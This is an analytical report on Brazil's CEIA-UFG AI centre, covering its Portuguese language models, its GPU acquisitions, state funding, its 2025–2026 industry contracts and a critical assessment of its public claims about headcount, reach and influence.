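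Daniel Fazzioni, a member of the GAIA team, trained a language model from scratch as coursework for UFG's AI degree. The model, Biatron, has 345 million parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In an early experiment, his software used only 3.6% of the GPU's theoretical computing capacity. Switching to Nvidia's training software raised this to 44.8%, although the final run reached 32%. Fazzioni (2025) reports in *Pré-Treino Eficiente de Modelos de Linguagem* that Biatron nearly matched an earlier Tucano model almost twice its size on Portuguese tests and beat small models from Google and others.

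Adapting an existing model is still attractive because it can save computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which puts GAIA's Portuguese training at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations and Biatron's training at about 6 × 10²⁰. Biatron is less than a tenth of GAIA's size but needed about twice the computation, because Google had already done most of GAIA's training.

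Sovereignty also depends on what developers publish. Tucano 2 is a family of Portuguese models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, from a project at the University of Bonn with German public funding. Corrêa and colleagues released their training recipes, logs and source code along with the models, so a Brazilian laboratory could reproduce and change their work from the beginning, which it can't do with GAIA. Publishing GAIA's training text, where copyright allows, would also help with the other half of Action 9, supplying Brazilian datasets.

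### Regulation and safety

The PBIA leaves the rules for AI to Congress. Fernandes told the Senate that the plan offers only technical support for regulation, and that the government was waiting for the Chamber of Deputies to finish its work on the subject. This support includes guides to responsible AI and R$40 million for a national centre on algorithmic transparency.

The papers on the plan don't mention any role for CEIA in Bill 2338/2023, the proposed national AI law, or in Goiás's own AI law. This is weak evidence that it had none, since documents about investment would be unlikely to mention such a role.

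CEIA briefly addresses safety on GAIA's public page. The developers warn that the model may repeat stereotypes from Wikipedia and scientific articles and can state false information as fact. They advise users to add safeguards and not to rely on it for high-stakes decisions without human oversight. The page has no measurements of bias, harmful output or false statements, so users can't tell how common these problems are. Corrêa and colleagues went further for Tucano 2, building a tool to rate the toxicity of training text.

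Such measurements would help the organisations that planned to try GAIA. One of them, the health insurer Unimed Fesp, wanted to use it to check diagnoses of spinal disc disease in medical records, where a mistake could affect a patient's insurance claim.

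## Expansion, new contracts and public claims, 2025 to 2026

### New computers

CEIA already had 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs in early 2025, when it began to receive 64 B200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. O Popular reported that CEIA bought them with AKCIT, an Embrapii competence centre at UFG for immersive technologies such as virtual reality. The B200s come in eight servers of eight GPUs each. CEIA calls each server a supercomputer, so "eight supercomputers" and "64 GPUs" refer to the same purchase.

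The servers cost R$40 million, or R$5 million each, according to peq42's *First 8 Latin-American A.I. Super computer to be Built in Goiás, Brazil*, a blog summary of a report by the technology site Canaltech. The state government, Fapeg and Embrapii provided the money, but it is unclear how much each contributed. The DGX A100 of 2021 had cost R$1.4 million. Telma Soares called the new system a "POD", Nvidia's word for servers linked into one cluster, so the price probably includes networking equipment.

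CEIA expected its computing capacity to grow about 12 times, but O Popular's other figures imply about ten times. If one B200 server does the work of 3.5 H100 servers, the eight new B200 servers equal 28 H100 servers, which brings the total from three to 31.

That is still a big change for a university. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At the 32% efficiency of Fazzioni's final Biatron run, the 64 chips could repeat GAIA's Portuguese training in about two hours. But training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, a scale Meta reached with Llama 3 in 2024, would take them more than four years. The purchase makes it much easier for CEIA to adapt open-weight models, but training large models of its own remains impractical.

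The whole system was due to be running in the second half of 2025. When CEIA announced the purchase at an Nvidia conference, three servers had arrived in Goiânia, where the state's data centre was to house them temporarily. The other five were due by July, and CEIA planned to install them in a new data centre on the UFG campus.

That data centre seems to have taken longer than planned. In 2026 O Popular reported that the university's technology park was only beginning to install a modular data centre, known as the AI Factory. It belongs to Lamcad, an advanced computing laboratory, and will house all 12 of CEIA's supercomputers. That total matches the eight B200 servers, three H100 servers and the DGX A100, so none of the order seems to have been cancelled. The B200s may have been running elsewhere in the meantime, but there is no public confirmation of when all 64 came into use.

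CEIA's system is large for a Brazilian university. The University of Campinas opened its own AI cluster in December 2025 with 28 GPUs, according to Jornal da Unicamp (2025). The federal government plans a much bigger AI supercomputer, which will go to a science park linked to the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, according to Vilela (2026) in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. It is expected to cost just over R$1 billion, about 25 times the price of CEIA's servers. The government had given a figure of R$1.9 billion in October 2025. As of August 2026, it had not published the call for bids.

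### The state's R$78 million

On 25 June 2026 Governor Daniel Vilela promised CEIA R$78 million for the period from 2026 to 2031. R$40 million of this is for a data centre and an autonomous-vehicle laboratory. The sum equals the reported price of the B200s, but it is new funding.

*Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento* (Paulo, 2026) describes the data centre as a shared facility for researchers, public bodies and partner companies. It is unclear how the data centre relates to Lamcad's AI Factory. The laboratory will have ground and air vehicles, sensors, onboard computers and controlled test areas. It could help CEIA's work with Synkar, because engineers can repeat a test on a closed course, which is hard to do in traffic.

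The state wants CEIA to use the other R$38 million to support more than 130 grant holders at a time, including students, developers and researchers with doctorates. If CEIA spent the money evenly over five years and only on these grants, each would be worth at most about R$4,900 a month. But the plan also includes bringing Brazilian researchers home from abroad, hosting foreign ones, sending students to research centres in other countries and supporting start-ups. O Popular also lists "frontier AI", meaning autonomous agents and advanced reasoning systems.

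The governor said the state had already contracted almost R$50 million with CEIA, about four times what Fapeg first planned in 2019. The new programme would roughly double the yearly amount, to between R$13 million and R$16 million. It is still a promise, made just over three months before the October 2026 election for governor. The state has cut research money before, freezing much of Fapeg's budget in the year it accredited CEIA.

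The plan includes helping other universities in Goiás open AI centres modelled on CEIA. Paulo (2026, *Com suporte do Ceia, UEG e universidades privadas de Goiás*) names the State University of Goiás and the Federal University of Catalão as likely beneficiaries, and private universities can join too. Participating universities would get mentoring for their researchers, time on the data centre's machines and joint projects with local companies.

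However, each university must pay for its own premises and basic infrastructure. An official at the state's innovation secretariat told Paulo that CEIA's money could not go towards other universities' facilities. Shared computing removes one of the biggest costs of AI research, because people can use the GPUs from another city. Still, the offer is worth more to universities that already have AI researchers than to those that would have to hire them.

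The state is also creating an innovation and AI district. The founders told Campos that the district would give start-ups infrastructure and mentoring, and give students internships and projects, so that talented people would not need to leave Goiás. They also said it was "perfectly achievable" for the state to be among the world's AI leaders within ten years, but did not say how this would be measured.

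### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

Monteiro (2026) reports in *Projetos do CEIA-UFG devem transformar R$ 118 milhões em investimentos* that CEIA signed 50 contracts in 2026, worth more than R$118 million. The average is about R$2.4 million, compared with roughly R$1.5 million for the 67 Embrapii projects it had signed by December 2023. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, and the older figure excludes contracts outside Embrapii. The R$118 million is for agreed work, much of which CEIA will do later because projects last from eight months to two years.

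Several clients are electricity companies. The Enel group wants tools for customer service and administrative work, and Light, which supplies Rio de Janeiro, wants an AI platform for its internal processes. CEIA is still working with Cemig on EnergyGPT, which began before 2026. Brazilian law requires electricity companies to spend part of their revenue on research, which gives them a reason to look for partners like CEIA.

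CEIA is working with Synkar again, this time trying to make the AI systems in the company's robots and vehicles use less energy without performing worse. It is also developing tools with the manufacturer WEG to make factory processes more efficient.

CEIA is also working with DGS Industrial on a vessel for the Brazilian navy that can sail without a crew. The researchers are developing algorithms to steer it and identify obstacles on its route. Monteiro does not give the vessel's mission.

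The health projects involve the software company Pacto and Ceonc, a cancer hospital in the southern city of Cascavel. They aim to find patterns in people's behaviour and adapt recommendations to each person. Telma Soares said the centre anonymises personal data and handles it in controlled environments, as Brazil's data protection law requires. These protections matter particularly for behavioural records, because a few unusual details can identify someone even without a name.

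She also said that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as analyse information, were among the most common requests in 2026. CEIA's host institute already had agent projects in June 2025. The Universidade Federal de Goiás list of projects from that month includes a sales agent that analyses voice and text conversations with customers, and agents that find financial education videos and arrange them into lessons. Anderson Soares was coordinating projects on emotional speech synthesis and on predicting when shops need to restock.

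One project on the list, which analyses user feedback, is a good example of how the researchers adapt language models for organisations. A large "teacher" model processes examples of the organisation's data, and the researchers train a smaller "student" model on the results. The organisation can then run the student on its own machines without the teacher, which is cheaper and keeps the data private. But the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, so the project includes designing tests specific to the organisation's work.

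Telma Soares told Monteiro that some of the centre's research had reached the prototype stage and was close to becoming products, but most of the projects contracted in 2026 were at an early stage. She did not name the prototypes. EnergyGPT and the work with Synkar are plausible candidates because they started earlier, but that is only a guess. The record on the navy vessel, the Enel tools and the other projects so far contains only aims.

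### Three conference papers

Researchers at AKCIT and CEIA had three papers accepted for the main track of a conference in China, O Popular reports. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scientific society for research on language processing by computer, organised the conference. Arlindo Galvão, AKCIT's director, called the result unprecedented. UFG teams had won competitions at earlier editions, but in parallel tracks.

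A main-track paper needs an original contribution and is judged by reviewers from outside the university, whereas competition teams usually try to get the best score on a set task. The three acceptances are therefore some of the best independent evidence of the group's research quality. Three papers are few for a centre of more than 1,000 researchers, but most of its work is for clients, who have little reason to want papers.

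### The founders' views on AI and the economy

Anderson Soares argued that companies should take their problems to research institutes to be solved, speaking in June 2026 at the Brasília Summit, an event run by the newspaper Correio Braziliense and the business network Lide. *Professor destaca papel da IA para ampliar competitividade do Brasil* (Strickland, 2026) reports that he gave examples from digital platforms, insurance and delivery services. He also said that new professions grow out of specialised research and postgraduate study.

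Soares compared AI to earlier technological revolutions, which he said had all raised productivity by letting people do more for less. He presented AI as a window of opportunity for Brazil to become more competitive.

His division of labour between companies and universities matches how Embrapii funds CEIA. It helps researchers avoid building things nobody wants, but problems without a paying client can go unsolved. Telma Soares seemed to recognise this when the state announced its R$78 million, saying that basic research everywhere depends on public funding.

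Companies also don't always know what their problem is. Telma Soares told Monteiro that projects start with meetings to work out what the company needs. She told Borges that generative AI had increased demand, but that many firms then found they had to digitise their operations and prepare their data first. Some of the productivity gains Anderson Soares expects will therefore depend on this slow and fairly ordinary work.

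Telma Soares has also warned about Brazil's growing investment in data centres. The country has historically grown by exporting commodities, she told Borges, and building data centres for their own sake could make it "a new supplier of commodities". She wants data centres to come with training, technology transfer and software developed in Brazil.

Her concern makes economic sense. A data centre that only runs foreign companies' software uses Brazilian land and electricity, while most of the profit from the software goes abroad. CEIA sells research and trains specialists, so it would benefit from the policy she recommends. It also depends on imported technology, including Nvidia's GPUs and foreign open-weight models.

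Few people have publicly challenged either founder. Another professor came closest, with the more cautious view that AI brings efficiency only when it improves institutions and public services. Correio Braziliense reported this view in the same month as Soares's speech.

### Researchers, companies and money

Most figures for CEIA's size come from the centre, its founders or the state government:

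| Date | Researchers | Companies and projects | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 250 | 33 companies | About R$40 million in projects | O Popular |
| December 2023 | Not given | 67 Embrapii projects | More than R$100 million in those projects | ABES |
| Early 2025 | Not given | More than 60 current projects | Not given | peq42 |
| 17 June 2026 | Not given | 84 companies | Not given | Strickland |
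| 25 June 2026 | More than 1,000 | Not given | More than R$500 million since 2019 | Paulo |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 | About 90 active projects | Not given | Campos |
| August 2026 | More than 1,000 | 94 companies, more than 300 projects | More than R$500 million since 2019 | Borges |
| December 2026 | More than 1,200 | 50 contracts signed in 2026 | More than R$118 million in those contracts | Monteiro |

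The growth in researchers is believable, but nobody defines "researcher". The state's plan for CEIA includes students and developers among its grant holders, so many of the 1,200 may be students who work part-time. This also makes it hard to assess the claim, which Campos repeats, that CEIA is the largest AI centre in Latin America. It may be true by headcount, but a fair comparison would require counting people the same way at other centres.

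The difference between 84 and 94 companies may come from counting current clients in one case and all clients since 2019 in the other. The figure of 300 projects is harder to explain, because Embrapii's public list had just over 100 CEIA contracts at the end of January 2025. Adding all 50 contracts from 2026 would bring the total to just over 150, so about 150 more projects would have to come from the rest of 2025 or from outside Embrapii.

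The R$500 million is plausible if it includes all kinds of funding. The Embrapii projects up to 2023 account for R$100 million, the 2026 contracts for R$118 million, earlier state money for almost R$50 million and AKCIT for R$80 million. These add up to about R$350 million, so at least R$150 million would have to come from 2024, 2025 and other contracts. But the total would then combine companies' cash with public subsidies and perhaps the university's own in-kind contributions, so it wouldn't measure how much companies were willing to pay.

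### "70% of the population"

Anderson Soares told the Brasília Summit that about 70% of Brazilians use some technology that CEIA helped to make. Borges gives the centre's figure as more than 152 million people, which is about 71% of Brazil's roughly 213 million inhabitants. The two figures are probably the same estimate, and neither Soares nor the centre explained how they got it.

The easiest way to reach such a number would be to add up the customers of CEIA's clients. Electricity companies, insurers, banks and delivery apps have tens of millions of customers between them. This method has two problems.

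The first is double counting. Suppose three clients have 60 million, 50 million and 42 million customers. They add up to 152 million, but many people will be customers of more than one company. If everyone who used the two smaller companies also used the largest, the real total would be only 60 million.

The second is that a company's customers may never encounter CEIA's work. Recovery, for example, has more than 35 million customers but says the discounts from its CEIA project reached just over 6 million people. The gap is likely to be wider for clients whose projects ended with a prototype.

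To support the claim, CEIA would need to list the systems in everyday use and estimate how many different people each one affects. It seems reasonable to include people who don't know they are affected, such as a driver whose insurer uses Cilia's software. The true figure could well be in the tens of millions, but 70% of the population is unproven.

### Brazil's "most influential" person in AI

In August 2026 two companies, Deck and Nexus, ranked Anderson Soares the most influential Brazilian in AI in *Pulso 2026/2027*, their study of influential people in different parts of the economy. Both companies apparently belong to FSB Holding, a Brazilian communications group, which O Popular spells "FBS Holding". Alexandre Chiavegatto of the University of São Paulo and Anderson Rocha, a specialist in forensic computing and AI at the University of Campinas, came next on the list.

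It is unclear how Deck and Nexus measured influence. Counting press coverage, surveying executives and looking at social media would each favour different people. Soares told O Popular that he was surprised to come first but less surprised to be on the list, given his national reputation.

The result fits his prominence in business and the press better than it fits his university's research output, since UFG came last in Brandão's count of AI papers.
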